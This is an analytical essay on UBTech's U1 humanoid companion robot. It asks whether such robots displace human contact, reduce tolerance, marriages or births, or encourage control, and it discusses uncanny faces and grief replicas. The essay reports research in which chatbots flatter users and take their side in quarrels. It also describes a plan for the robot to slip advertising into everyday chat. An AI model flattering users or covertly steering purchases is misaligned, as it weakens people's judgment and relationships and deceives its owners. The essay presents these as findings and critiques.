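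These examples are weaker evidence for displacement than they seem. The grandmother's children had already moved away, and a pupil who expects people to laugh may not have been telling anyone her secrets before. Guo doesn't name the teachers or say how many pupils they meant. The pupils can't be U1 customers either, since UBTech sells only to adults. Guo concludes that a robot companion should supplement people rather than replace them, and might need an "anti-addiction" system with a daily time limit and reminders to call one's family.

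### Where would the hours come from?

The displacement argument assumes that owners will spend a lot of time with the robot, that they would otherwise have spent much of that time with people, and that they won't make it up later. The first assumption is plausible. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, reports that users of AI companions spend nearly four times as long with them as users of other chatbots, such as ChatGPT, spend with theirs.

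It is much less certain that this time would otherwise be spent with people. If Mrs Lin's ten hours a week with the robot replace television, her sister loses no time with her. If two of those hours would have gone to her sister and friends, Mrs Lin loses about a hundred hours of human company a year. Nobody has measured how much of the time owners spend with a humanoid robot would otherwise have gone to people.

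Companion robots could weaken relationships even for buyers who live alone, as Zhou Jian's typical customer does. A common objection is that many buyers have no relationship to displace, since they have no partner at home. But people who live alone have friends and relatives, and most of the Chinese companion users whom Liu and colleagues surveyed saw some of theirs in a typical week. A single 28-year-old who spends her evenings with a robot may also miss the chance to meet a partner.

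Defenders can also point out that people keep their friends alongside pets, games and novels. Some people do the same with AI partners. In interviews for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), five people described AI relationships that ran alongside human ones, and another ended her AI relationship after she began dating a person. Nearly a fifth of the Reddit discussions in *My Boyfriend is AI* were about fitting an AI companion in with family and partners, and some of those partners approved. However, several of the people interviewed about privacy hid the AI from their partner. These cases show that people can have both kinds of relationship, but not that the human ones stayed as close as before.

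Similar fears predate companion robots. *Living with AI Companions* cites a 1998 study by Robert Kraut and others, which found that people who used the internet more at home later talked less with their families. When the researchers followed up with some of the same people a few years later, most of the harm had gone. Chinese authorities have also worried about the influence of popular culture on relationships. According to *He is my savior, my guiding light in the dark*, a study of Chinese women with AI partners, they feared that the gentler male image popularised by Japanese and Korean culture would lead men to give up their traditional roles in romance and marriage.

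Precedents like the internet are a good reason to want evidence before panicking, but they are weak evidence that robots are harmless. The internet's early harm may have faded because people came to use it to reach each other. A companion robot takes the other person's place in the conversation, so it may be more like television than email.

### Do people see less of each other when they use AI?

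In the best experiment, Zhao, Kraut and colleagues had ChatGPT users go without AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. The two-week group had more in-person contact with others than the one-day group, by 0.18 standard deviations, and reported slightly more social support. The difference in time spent socializing was not statistically significant on average, but it grew over the two weeks.

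AI saves time that people could spend with friends, but time spent working hardly differed between the groups, so any hours that AI had been saving don't seem to have gone to friends.

The participants' comments suggest how contact increased. Of these, 7.7 percent mentioned turning to people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as by asking a colleague a question. About 9 percent mentioned more free time or fewer distractions from their devices. The largest group, 42 percent, reported little or no change, though almost as many said their social lives had improved.

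A U1 won't replace many questions to colleagues, but it could remove other small reasons for contact. The woman on Xiaohongshu wanted a robot to remind her to take her medicine. If a daughter rings her mother every evening to remind her to take her pills, and they then talk for ten minutes about the neighbours, a robot that gives the reminder removes the reason for the call.

In the experiment, loneliness fell further among participants who had held an AI account longest, but not among the heaviest daily users. If AI simply took time away from people, the heaviest users should have gained most from giving it up, so the result suggests that habits matter more than daily hours of use. Participants knew what they had given up and may have guessed what the researchers were looking for, although the researchers made the two groups more alike by asking the comparison group to abstain for one day.

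*Living with AI Companions* studies relevant software, but its evidence is correlational. Character.AI users who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with people in person. Use that was one standard deviation higher was associated with a decrease of 0.17 in time with people. Using chatbots as companions and confiding in them had similarly small associations with time spent with people.

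The comparison takes both chatbot use and time with people from the second survey, so it can't show which changed first. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* makes a related complaint about the strongest earlier studies, a four-week trial and a 12-month survey, neither of which had a comparison group that didn't use AI.

In another experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), Americans discussed personal problems with an AI for three weeks. Some used a sycophantic AI, which affirms whatever its user thinks, and others used a neutral one. The experiment found no difference in how much time the two groups spent with other people. It compared two kinds of AI, so it can't rule out that both took some time away from friends.

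A shorter experiment in the same paper shows how displacement might begin. The researchers asked 592 people to describe a personal problem and name someone they would normally discuss it with. Each person then discussed the problem with one of the two AIs. Those who got the sycophantic AI felt more strongly, by 0.26 standard deviations, that they had talked about the problem enough. The effect was somewhat larger when the person named was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner. The experiment ended there, so nobody knows how many participants still talked to that person about the problem.

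UBTech could use its waiting list to test whether the robots displace contact with people. It can't make robots fast enough for everyone who reserved one, so it could draw lots among customers who have paid to decide who gets one first. Both the winners and those still waiting would then be asked to log their time for a year. The displacement argument would be right if owners saw and called people less than those still waiting did, and if the gap remained after the novelty had worn off. It would be wrong if owners' contact with people held steady and time with the robot replaced time spent on television or the phone.

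### Does patience spoil people for each other?

The Weibo user who asked whether the U1 was progress or decline worried more about people losing tolerance for each other than about the time they would spend with robots. 艾 gives the fullest Chinese version of this worry. 艾 argues that people will first choose the robot's easier company when they are tired, then gradually find the waiting and compromise in real relationships hard to bear, and eventually stop making the effort. 艾 calls this reverse domestication, because the owner adapts to a robot that never argues.

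艾 supports the idea with John B. Calhoun's "Universe 25" experiment, in which mice with unlimited food and no predators stopped breeding and withdrew from one another. The experiment illustrates the argument but provides hardly any evidence for it, because the mice had no artificial companions and, as 艾 admits, no human environment fully corresponds to theirs.

The argument assumes that the companion is easier to be with than people are, that users' expectations change as a result, and that users tend to apply those expectations to other people and act on them. Nobody disputes the first assumption, since Zhou advertises the companion as easier company. It is doubtful that the expectations carry over to people. Dog owners don't expect their husbands to greet them as excitedly as their dogs do, and most readers of romantic novels don't expect their colleagues to behave like the heroes. People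 keep different standards for different kinds of company, though this may be harder when the companion talks like a person.

Higher expectations can also be an improvement. One young woman interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said that the man she had dated before her AI companion "would not listen at all". If the companion taught her to expect a partner to listen, she would hold her next boyfriend to a stricter but reasonable standard. Critics need to show that users lose patience with ordinary faults, such as forgetting to buy milk.

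Other participants in those interviews did describe unreasonable standards. One realised they wanted a partner to be "a little more obedient". Another said her companion, whose persona was a multimillionaire chief executive, had distorted her idea of what a partner might be like. A third had begun to care less about finding romance with a person, because the companion was close to her ideal type. Interviews like these show that such changes can happen and what they feel like, but not how often they happen or whether the AI caused them.

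Experiments on flattery come closer to testing this, but a companion can be patient without flattering. A good piano teacher, for example, is patient and still points out wrong notes. If the U1 is patient in that way, the results below apply to it only loosely.

In their three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about matters such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. At the end, people with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The difference was small (0.2 standard deviations), but it appeared within three weeks and with an AI that kept no memory between conversations.

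The researchers also asked people how well they felt understood by the AI and by other humans. Other humans scored 0.56 points higher than the AI in the neutral group, but only 0.13 points higher in the sycophantic group. People whose AI scored closest to the humans in their lives also tended to be less satisfied with those humans, as the lost-tolerance argument predicts. The sycophantic group's opinion of their social lives slipped a little, but they didn't feel less understood by others or, as far as the trial measured, withdraw from them. The result shows only that a sycophantic AI is worse than a neutral one, not that it is worse than having no AI.

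Tolerance is harder in a quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first checked how much ordinary chatbots flatter their users. They gave 11 AI models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 percent of these cases.

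The team then ran two randomised experiments. In one, 804 people read about an imaginary dispute and an AI's verdict on it. Those whose AI took their side were 28 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship than those whose AI did not. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a live chatbot for eight rounds. Those with a flattering chatbot were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship, a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale. They were also surer that they had been right, and their chatbot mentioned the other person less often.

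The drop from 28 to 10 percent is a reason not to apply results from imaginary quarrels to real ones. The smaller figure still matters, because a couple who argue every week have many chances to apologise. However, both experiments measured people's stated intentions after a single session, and nobody checked whether they apologised.

The comparison group also complicates the result, because the other AI in the imaginary disputes followed the human consensus that the user had behaved badly. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people readier to apologise, not from flattery making them more stubborn. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this problem in an additional study of 1,099 people by comparing the sycophantic AI with a neutral one. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic AI were no more likely to blame the other person and no worse at taking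 that person's perspective. The two teams used different questions, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that much of the harm from a flattering companion comes from the lack of criticism that an honest friend would have given.

Customers may prefer a sycophantic robot. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. A setting that let U1 owners choose a more argumentative robot would probably not help most of them.

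### Can a companion be good practice?

People may also carry good habits over from a companion to other humans. A shy man might rehearse asking a colleague to dinner until he can do it without stammering. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey in which 18 percent of teenagers used AI companions to practise social interaction. It also describes a six-week study in which people who used a companion came to feel more connected to their university than people who received nothing.

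This evidence is encouraging but limited. The survey shows that teenagers try to practise but doesn't show that they improve, and almost any friendly attention might be better than receiving nothing. A robot that always says yes can help the shy man with his opening sentence, but he also needs to learn what to do when the colleague says no. A companion that sometimes disagreed, acted bored or tried to talk about its own day would be better training, but it would be less like the product Zhou describes.

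Chinese evidence on practice or tolerance is scarce. In the student survey that 艾 cites, more than a fifth agreed that they only wanted to chat with AI, not real people. 艾 attributes this to dependence on AI, but these students could equally have had nobody sympathetic to talk to before they tried a chatbot.

A convincing test would have to include users' human partners, since people who have become less tolerant may not notice it themselves. Researchers could film couples discussing a real disagreement, give one partner in half of the couples a companion robot for six months, and film them all again. Strangers would then watch the films without knowing who had a robot. If they saw users listening and compromising less, and the users' partners agreed, the argument that companion robots make people less tolerant would be well supported. If the couples argued as they had before, even though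 users found the robot far more patient than their partners, people could evidently hold robots and humans to different standards.

### Could robots reduce marriages and births?

Zhou raised the subject of births himself. 阿尔法工场 reports that he spent nearly an hour of the launch on the grand prospects for humanoid robots, including the industry's effect on the birth rate, but not what he thought that effect would be. *能做心理疗愈 颜值帅气大方 优必选超仿生人形机器人订单破万* (杜, 2026) summarises his strategy in three stages. Robots first take over dangerous and repetitive work, then provide company in daily life, and finally merge with human life until no boundary remains. The summary doesn't mention births. He may have meant that robots will make up for missing workers, a common idea in China that CNN's *China has another solution to its shrinking population* (2026) describes, but this is a guess.

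艾 argues that robots will make the shortage of children worse, citing a 2025 study from the Institute of Psychology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to 艾, the study found that young Chinese people want children less when they see AI robots as a substitute for human emotional support. 艾 doesn't give the sample size or the size of the effect, or explain whether the researchers changed people's views of robots or only asked about them. If they only asked, disappointment with other people could explain both the view of robots and the weaker desire for children. 艾 also gives no figures showing that people who want children less go on to have fewer.

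In contrast, Tan, Qi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 551 people in China for *A study on the pathways through which pet ownership influences fertility intentions* and found that pet owners tended to want children more than people without pets did. The researchers suggest that daily care for an animal makes people look forward to parenthood. But this too is a correlation, and people who enjoy looking after others may simply want both pets and children. Still, the finding is evidence against the belief that any substitute for human company makes people want children less. A U1 would give its owner much less practice at caring than a pet does, because it needs little more than charging and a wipe with a damp cloth.

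Chinese research mostly attributes low birth rates to other causes. *The impact of multidimensional intergenerational support on fertility intentions* identifies the money and time needed to raise children as key deterrents. *Emotional intelligence and childbearing affective reward expectation among female healthcare workers* notes that earlier studies focused on education and housing costs, maternity allowances and childcare, but argues that emotions also matter. These studies examine why people don't have children rather than why they don't marry. Expensive housing could plausibly discourage both, but the studies can't show how many single people would give it as their reason for not marrying.

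The number of robots is tiny compared with China's roughly 280 million single adults. If all 13,361 reservations became sales to single adults, about one in 21,000 of them would own a U1. Zhou hopes to have the capacity to make 50,000 next year, according to 证券时报's *优必选创始人周剑：情绪陪伴市场有4亿至5亿需求量仍未满足 机器人将成AI最核心交互终端*. That would be one for every 5,600 single adults, and at that rate UBTech would need 56 years to make enough for one percent of them.

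Even under implausibly pessimistic assumptions, the U1 would have little effect on marriages and births in China. If UBTech sold 50,000 robots in a year, all to people who would otherwise have married and had a baby that year, the loss would equal at most 0.8 percent of the 6.11 million marriages registered in 2024 and 0.6 percent of the 7.92 million births recorded in 2025. China's population had already been shrinking for four years before anyone could order a U1.

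This argument is stronger against companion apps, which cost little or nothing and can reach millions of people without being manufactured. But *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* notes that research on romantic chatbots is observational, with no randomised trials, so nobody has shown that having an AI partner makes people less willing to date.

Any effect on births should appear in dating years earlier. Researchers could offer a companion app to half of a large group of single people who say they want a partner, then count the dates and new couples in each half over the next two years. The claim about marriage would be worth taking seriously if the app's users had fewer of both, and would have little support if the numbers were equal.

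## What does a lifelike body, made to order, change?

An app can already listen to its user, remember last month's conversation and take the user's side in a quarrel, so most of the harms that critics expect from the U1 could happen without a robot. 顾 (2026), in *1.3万人抢着下单的优必选机器人*, reported that people could start talking to the U1's characters in UBTech's UWorld app on launch day, eleven weeks before the first robots were due. The robot's buyers, who pay at least 119,800 yuan, are therefore paying mainly for a body they can look at and touch, which UBTech says it can model on a particular person.

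Bai Huiren, who teaches philosophy at Zhejiang University, told Gu that a companion doesn't need to look human, since pets and plants also give steady emotional support. Bai thinks robot makers copy the human form because people find it easy to understand and because it sells. Pets and plants are good evidence that companionship doesn't require a human shape, but that shape may still affect the people who live with the robot.

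### In the room or on a screen

A study of dieters comes close to comparing a companion with a body to the same companion without one. In *Robots at Home* (2008), Cory Kidd and Cynthia Breazeal asked 45 people who wanted to lose weight to record what they ate and how much they exercised, using a small talking robot, a computer running much the same program, or a paper diary. On average they kept this up for about 51 days with the robot, 36 with the computer and 27 with the diary. They also felt closer to the robot than to the computer.

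That robot did not look like a person. It had a simple head with large eyes, and a touchscreen on its chest. Lifelike skin can't explain why people kept using it, so a much cheaper robot might hold an owner's attention as well as a U1 does. A body that keeps people coming back for two more weeks is useful when they are dieting, but it could also make it harder for owners to use a companion robot less.

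Jamy Li's *The Benefit of Being Physically Present* (2015) reviewed 33 experiments that compared robots with characters on screens. People generally found a robot more persuasive and liked it better when it was in the room than when they saw it on video. A robot on video did no better than an animated character, which suggests that sharing a room matters more than having a body. Li counted the direction of the results but did not pool their sizes, so the review can't show how large the advantage is.

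Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues (2011) had a robot ask people to move some books and then to throw a pile of them in the rubbish. People were more willing to throw the books away when the robot was beside them than when it appeared on a live video feed. The researchers saw this as a sign of trust, although some participants may have complied because refusing felt awkward.

Either explanation matters for the U1 because Zhou Jian hopes to earn money from its recommendations. He told 凤凰网科技 that the robot could learn from everyday chat that its owner likes the singer Jay Chou, then mention that a ticket site has a concert coming up. It might also notice that its owner always wears dark T-shirts and suggest a white one. If people find it harder to refuse a robot in the room, its recommendations will sell more than the same words on a phone. Owners also may not recognise them as advertising.

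A lifelike body also offers touch, which a screen can't. UBTech said at the launch that someone hugging a U1 can feel its body heat while the robot senses the person's heartbeat, according to 顾. Wu Heng's rival robot, Su Yan, has cheeks that warm up to imitate shyness. Wu told 胡 that most people want to touch a really lifelike robot and would be disappointed if it didn't respond.

Block and Kuchenbecker give some support to this in *Softness, Warmth, and Responsiveness Improve Robot Hugs* (2019). They had 30 people hug different versions of a large research robot. People preferred it padded and warm, and wanted it to let go when they did. The U1 Pro could meet the first two preferences, but its arms stay where its owner puts them, so she would have to wrap them around herself and remove them afterwards.

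A body also brings dangers that an app lacks. 艾 mentions a demonstration at the hacking contest GEEKCON 2025, where researchers hacked a humanoid robot and controlled its movements. A similar attack on the Ultra, which can walk, could injure someone. A hacker who took over a Lite or a Pro could do little with its limbs but could watch and listen through it, as with a hacked phone, and its cameras would be at eye level in the living room.

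### The uncanny valley

Masahiro Mori, a professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, proposed in 1970 that people warm to robots as the robots become more human-like, but only up to a point. Affection gives way sharply to unease when the likeness is almost perfect, then recovers for a real human being. Mori called this drop the uncanny valley. He placed corpses and realistic artificial hands in it, and thought that movement would make the unease worse. He advised designers to aim for a robot that looks only moderately human.

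Mori had no measurements, and researchers took decades to collect good ones. In *Navigating a social world with robot partners* (2016), Mathur and Reichling asked people to rate photographs of 80 real robot faces, from plainly mechanical to almost human. As the faces became more human, the ratings rose, fell and rose again, much as Mori had predicted. In a game where people could entrust money to the robots, they also trusted those with faces in the valley less. However, participants saw only still photographs and never met the robots.

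The evidence for Mori's claim about movement is weaker. Piwek, McKay and Pollick (2014) animated computer-generated characters and found that movement made even the eerie ones more acceptable. Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015) reviewed the evidence for several explanations of the uncanny valley and found the best support for mismatch, the idea that people are uneasy when some features look much more human than others, as when a realistic face has artificial eyes.

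A mismatch between realistic skin and a less lifelike face would explain the complaints about the U1 rather well. Reuters describes skin with visible pores, blood vessels and fingerprints. Chen Bai blamed viewers' discomfort on the robots' empty gaze and lack of small facial expressions. If the mismatch is the cause, UBTech could make the unease worse by improving the skin before the eyes, because better skin leads people to expect a living face.

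Others weren't disturbed. 凤凰网科技 reported that the robots seemed more doll-like than uncanny, and that one visitor compared them to the sweetly vacant young women popular online. According to 顾, a livestream viewer said in the chat that the robot passed for a person from a distance but was clearly a machine close up. 杜, writing in a Shenzhen newspaper, felt as if she had walked into a talent show for boy bands and girl groups, and praised the robots as flawless idols. These are the impressions of a few writers and spectators, and nobody has published ratings from a proper sample of people who met the U1.

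They had also spent only minutes with it. An owner may get used to the face within a week, or find its strangeness harder to ignore at night if she lives alone. The unease is mainly a commercial problem for UBTech, and it may even give an owner some protection, since a companion that always looks slightly wrong is hard to mistake for a person.

### A handsome figure that never objects

The launch fit poorly with UBTech's later insistence, reported by TechNode, that it sells emotional companionship and not a romantic partner. Its theme was "love is eternal", and 阿尔法工场 points out that the company chose to found the UWorld brand on 20 May, a date that Chinese couples celebrate because "5-20" sounds a little like "I love you". Tan Min told the audience that the male robot, Nix, had to have a clear, hard jawline and that the female one, Una, follows an Eastern ideal of beauty.

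艾's essay of 27 July in the Economic Observer describes a more explicit brief, in which the company asked designers to consider the female robot's waist-to-hip ratio and to outline the male robot's abdominal muscles. Nix wears a suit and gold-rimmed glasses, like the domineering chief executives of Chinese romantic fiction, and Una wears a tight outfit. UBTech stresses that the robots have no sexual function. But 凤凰网科技 reported that visitors to the launch touched a seated female robot in very short shorts more than any other, and that reporters laughed knowingly when someone asked Zhou whether the U1 was waterproof.

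Customers have less choice over the body than the early publicity implied. In June the National Business Daily reported that buyers could customise the robot's looks in many ways, and passed on a worry that some would order one closely resembling a real person. By launch day, staff at UBTech's online shop were telling 顾 that buyers could change only the hair, clothes and make-up, because anything more would mean altering the robot's structure and moulds. The shop still called the U1 a customised product when explaining why buyers who changed their minds couldn't return it.

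艾 thinks such a design misleads people about what intimacy is. The essay borrows an idea from the philosopher Liu Yuedi, that a machine moves further from real feeling the better it simulates it, and concludes that the U1 sells a carefully tuned sense of being understood. It then makes an argument about control, which runs roughly as follows:

1. However its owner behaves, a U1 will not leave, resist or ask for anything.
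2. UBTech sells this compliance together with an attractive body, so the customer learns that a companion can be designed.
3. An owner who lives with such a robot comes to see intimacy as something one person may control.
4. He then expects the same control over human partners.
5. Human relationships need equality and negotiation, so he becomes worse at them.

The description of the robot is mostly accurate, although "absolute obedience" is 艾's phrase and UBTech could program a U1 to object to insults. Few people would dispute that good relationships need some equality. The argument therefore depends on two intermediate claims, that living with the robot changes what an owner thinks intimacy is and that this change affects other people. 艾 offers no direct evidence for either.

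Bai gave 顾 a milder version of the same worry, saying that if many people form close relationships with companion robots, they may come to see compliance as the ideal and lose the ability to handle disagreement. This overlaps with the fear that owners will lose patience with ordinary friction, such as a wife coming home late. 艾's charge is more serious, because a man who thinks his wife needs his permission to go out wants to control her.

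艾 adds that the robot is both a tool and something like a partner, and that neither law nor custom has settled what counts as mistreating it or being unfaithful to it. 艾 argues that people go too far more easily where no rules exist. That conclusion seems hasty, since no law forbids shouting at a teddy bear either, and most people who own one don't mistreat it.

### The older argument about sex robots

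Philosophers had argued about artificial partners for years before the U1. They usually discussed sex robots, which the U1 is not, but much of their argument concerns human-like figures that cannot refuse, and that part also applies to the U1.

Martha Nussbaum's essay *Objectification* (1995) lists seven ways of treating a person as a thing, including owning someone, ignoring their choices and feelings, and regarding them as interchangeable with others of the same type. A robot is a thing, so its owner does it no wrong by treating it as one. The objection has to be about the people it resembles, above all women, whom its owner may come to see as things too.

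Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist who helped start the Campaign Against Sex Robots, made that case in *The Asymmetrical 'Relationship'* (2015). She compared sex robots to prostitution, where she said only the buyer's wishes count and the seller becomes an object. She argued that a robot built on that model would strengthen the idea that one party's feelings can be ignored during sex. Critics object that many sex workers don't recognise themselves in this description, and that a machine has no feelings to ignore.

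Robert Sparrow's *Robots, Rape, and Representation* (2017) shows why giving the robot a will of its own is not an easy solution. If a realistic female robot can refuse sex, some users will enjoy overriding the refusal, in effect acting out a rape. If it cannot refuse, it may present women as always available. A companion without sexual functions raises a milder version of this problem. UBTech could let the U1 end a conversation when its owner bullies it, but an owner who wanted to dominate something might enjoy provoking it into trying to leave the conversation.

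Defenders of these robots start with people who can't find a partner. Neil McArthur's *The Case for Sexbots* (2017) argues that robots could bring them pleasure and comfort, and could also help couples whose desires differ. David Levy's *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007) had gone further, predicting that people would fall in love with robots and marry them. The argument about people without partners is strong, though limited. Forbidding a disabled widower a robot for the sake of women's equality would impose a definite loss on him for a benefit nobody has measured.

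John Danaher's *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate* (2017) separates two claims that critics tend to treat as one, that the robots stand for a bad idea about women or sex and that they cause harm by doing so. Danaher replies that designers can change what a robot stands for, and that the harm is an open empirical question. 艾's essay is stronger with this distinction. Una's figure presents a narrow idea of what women should look like, and people can object to it as they would to an advertisement, but whether Una makes her owner controlling is a separate question.

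### Do habits with robots carry over to people?

There is little evidence on this question. Döring, Mohseni and Walter (2020) reviewed research on sex dolls and sex robots and found much debate about their effects but hardly any studies that measured those effects.

Harper, Lievesley and Wanless (2022) surveyed sex doll owners, most of them men, in one of the few studies to compare owners with other people. The owners were more inclined than non-owners to see women as unknowable and the world as dangerous. They reported no greater inclination to sexual aggression, and if anything less. This doesn't support the most alarming prediction about dolls, but it doesn't show that dolls are harmless either. Men who already found women baffling may have bought dolls for that reason, and people don't always admit to aggressive wishes in a questionnaire.

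In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (2021), Hiniker, Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether children carry habits learned from machines over to people. They let 22 children talk to on-screen characters that sometimes slowed down, and taught them to say "bungo" to speed the characters up. Most of the children later tried the word on a parent who spoke slowly, usually as a shared joke, but few tried it on a researcher they hardly knew.

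Adults presumably choose at least as carefully. An owner who orders his U1 to be quiet is more likely to try that at home, with somebody who can't easily leave, than at work, where he would lose his job. Controlling behaviour also does the most harm at home, so his politeness to strangers is little reassurance.

Companion robots are often compared with violent video games. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019) surveyed about a thousand British teenagers and their carers, and found no link between playing violent games and aggressive behaviour. This suggests that people can act something out in fiction without doing it in life. But the comparison becomes weaker the closer the U1 comes to providing the lasting bond UBTech promises. A player knows he is in a game that will end, while the U1 is meant to be part of its owner's daily life for years, using his name and remembering his mother's birthday.

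On balance, 艾 describes a possible harm but doesn't show that it is likely. It would be most plausible for an owner who already wants control and uses the robot to practise it. Many owners would treat the robot kindly, and by the same reasoning they would form a good habit. Defenders of the argument can't easily claim that habits of domination affect how owners treat people but habits of kindness don't.

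### When the buyer is a woman

The would-be buyers in the Chinese coverage were women, although the argument about objectification assumes a man buying a female figure. At least two of the women played otome games. People from otome companies came to see the robots before the launch, according to 凤凰网科技, and Zhou said that many well-known character brands had already approached him. One fan told the National Business Daily in June that a U1 tied to an otome game and priced at about 100,000 yuan would sell out.

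Women can objectify men too, and Nix's jawline and stomach muscles are selling points just as Una's waist is. But Richardson's argument is much weaker for a male robot, because it doesn't add to a long history of men treating women almost as property. 艾's argument about control doesn't depend on the owner's sex, so it should apply to both robots or neither.

A buyer may also want compliance for safety rather than control. A woman who has lived with a violent man could value a male companion that weighs 42 kg and cannot hit her. None of the women in the coverage gave this reason; they talked mainly about looks and price.

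Nix is also an odd character for a compliant machine. The domineering chief executive of romantic fiction is exciting because he gives in to nobody except, reluctantly, the heroine. If he agrees with her from the first evening, that story is lost. The otome players Ding Yu interviewed liked a surgeon who hurried past the heroine to reach his patient, and a robot that is always available might soon bore them.

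### How UBTech plans to copy a person

At the U1's launch, UBTech announced a donation programme alongside its new ethics committee. It plans to give away 100 customised U1s in 2026. These will be replicas, made to look or sound like a particular person, living or dead.

In its release, UBTech names two techniques, "3D facial reconstruction" and "voiceprint-based identity replication", but doesn't explain either. Facial reconstruction normally means building a digital model of a head from a scan, or from photographs and video if the person has died. UBTech would then presumably make a mould from the model, cast a silicone skin and fit it over the motors. Voice-cloning software analyses recordings of a person's voice and generates new sentences that sound like it. UBTech also promises that each replica will have its own long-term memory system.

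The face may be the harder part to customize, because each one needs its own mould. UBTech's engineers also had to measure how every motor pulls the standard skin, and a broader jaw or thinner cheeks would change those measurements. The shop said it couldn't offer custom faces in the near future, which suggests that the company hadn't yet solved these problems for ordinary orders.

A replica of someone's mind depends on what that person left behind. A manager at the Hangzhou company 心识宇宙, which has no stated connection with UBTech, told 谢 that AI can gradually copy someone's traits by learning from their real words and ways of reasoning, and that preserving "a real me" was already possible. But a mother's text messages may contain hundreds of reminders to eat properly and nothing about her first marriage, so a replica asked about the marriage would have to refuse or invent an answer.

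Accounts of who will receive the robots differ. UBTech's English release lists old people who live alone, families in difficulty, and children separated from one or both parents. Cheng's report for KrASIA lists seniors whose children have left home, families who lost their only child, and families of people the state honours as martyrs. The mention of children is puzzling, since UBTech restricts the U1 to adults.

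It is also unclear whom the robots will copy. 艾 describes them as replicas of dead relatives and friends, while the release refers only to "designated individuals". Old people in an empty nest usually have living children, so a robot could copy a son who works in another city rather than a late husband. Unlike the husband, the son can agree to the replica, correct it and phone his mother himself, though he may phone less often once she has it.

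### Comfort and grief

The case for a replica is easiest to see for parents who have lost an only child. Many are too old to have another, and they face old age without the child they expected to have beside them. Hearing their child's voice again at dinner might make the evening bearable. Families already keep photographs, recordings and letters, and few people think them deluded for talking to a portrait.

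Some research on grief also supports this. *Continuing Bonds* (Klass, Silverman and Nickman, 1996) presents evidence that many healthy mourners keep up a relationship with the dead person, for instance by asking themselves what a father would have advised. This evidence challenged an older view that mourners must detach themselves from the dead to recover. If the book is right, a replica could help someone maintain a bond that would have lasted anyway.

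艾 objects that death ends a relationship and that the living have to bear the loss. On this view, a replica lets them put off saying goodbye, so they may take longer to accept the loss or form new relationships. This is too strict as a general account of grief, since many people recover without letting go of the person who died. But hearing a machine speak as a dead father is different from imagining what he would say, because the machine produces replies he never gave, while a mourner who imagines them remains aware that he is gone.

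The danger is probably greatest for the people on UBTech's list. Lundorff, Holmgren and colleagues (2017) estimated that about one bereaved adult in ten develops prolonged grief disorder, an intense, persistent longing that disrupts ordinary life. Parents who have lost a child are at higher risk. A replica might relieve their longing for a few hours, only for it to return whenever the battery ran out.

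A physical body makes this worse. A grieving mother can close a chatbot app, but a full-size Pro stays in the chair where she left it, with her son's face, and is switched off for most of the day. Mori put the corpse in the uncanny valley, and a motionless replica looks uncomfortably like one. Diel and Lewis (2022) found that distortions look more uncanny in a familiar face than in an unfamiliar one, so a mother would notice faults in the copy that a visitor would miss.

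### Consent, deception and what grief chatbots have shown

Humanoid.guide pointed out soon after the launch that the programme raises questions of identity and consent. People can agree to a replica of themselves only while they are alive, and few have left instructions. A widow may feel she knows what her husband would have wanted, while his sister is appalled by the replica. Bernard Marr, a technology consultant, accepts that replicas could give comfort but warns that they could also interfere with grief and give deepfakes a physical body. He finds it similarly troubling to copy a living person without permission.

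Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024), in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, argue that both the person copied and the person who will talk to the copy need to consent. In one of their invented cases, a dying father secretly pays for a long subscription to a chatbot of himself, and his adult children receive messages they never asked for and can't stop. The paper also recommends that companies provide a dignified way to retire a replica, perhaps with a small ceremony. This would be even more necessary for the U1, since the family would have to decide what to do with the robot's body.

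A recipient of sound mind knows that the replica is a robot, so UBTech wouldn't be deceiving her in the ordinary sense. Someone with dementia may not know, or may forget. Sparrow and Sparrow argued in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) that robots comfort old people largely by leading them to believe that something cares about them when nothing does. Relatives could reply that they already tell a confused grandmother that her husband is at work, but they can judge, each time she asks, whether that lie is kind. China's Interim Measures restrict the imitation of relatives.

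Chinese companies already sell on-screen copies of the dead. For *Deepfakes of your dead loved ones are a booming Chinese business* (2024), Zeyi Yang interviewed Sun Kai, who regularly video-calls a digital copy of his late mother and tells it about his work. Sun co-founded a company that sells such copies, so he is not a typical customer.

The research is still small-scale. Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues (2023), in *The "Conversation" about Loss*, interviewed ten mourners who had used chatbots, some to imitate the person they had lost. They knew they were talking to software, contrary to the assumption that such users must be confused. Several valued the chance to say things they had left unsaid, and to talk about the death after friends had tired of the subject. These findings are encouraging, but people who found the experience upsetting may have stopped early or been less willing to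 discuss it, and ten interviews can't show whether the chatbots shortened anyone's grief.

In *The Ethics of "Deathbots"* (2022), Nora Freya Lindemann proposed treating chatbots that imitate the dead as medical devices, to be properly trialled and then used under professional supervision. Her caution suits UBTech's programme for bereaved parents. The company says its replicas will provide "structured psychological support services", but the release names no therapist or hospital that would run them and describes no way for a recipient to return the robot.

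As of early December, no news report had mentioned the delivery of a replica. The shipments that UBTech reported to the National Business Daily in September were for customers with reservations, and the donated robots are not among those reservations.

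## What do China's rules require of companion robots?

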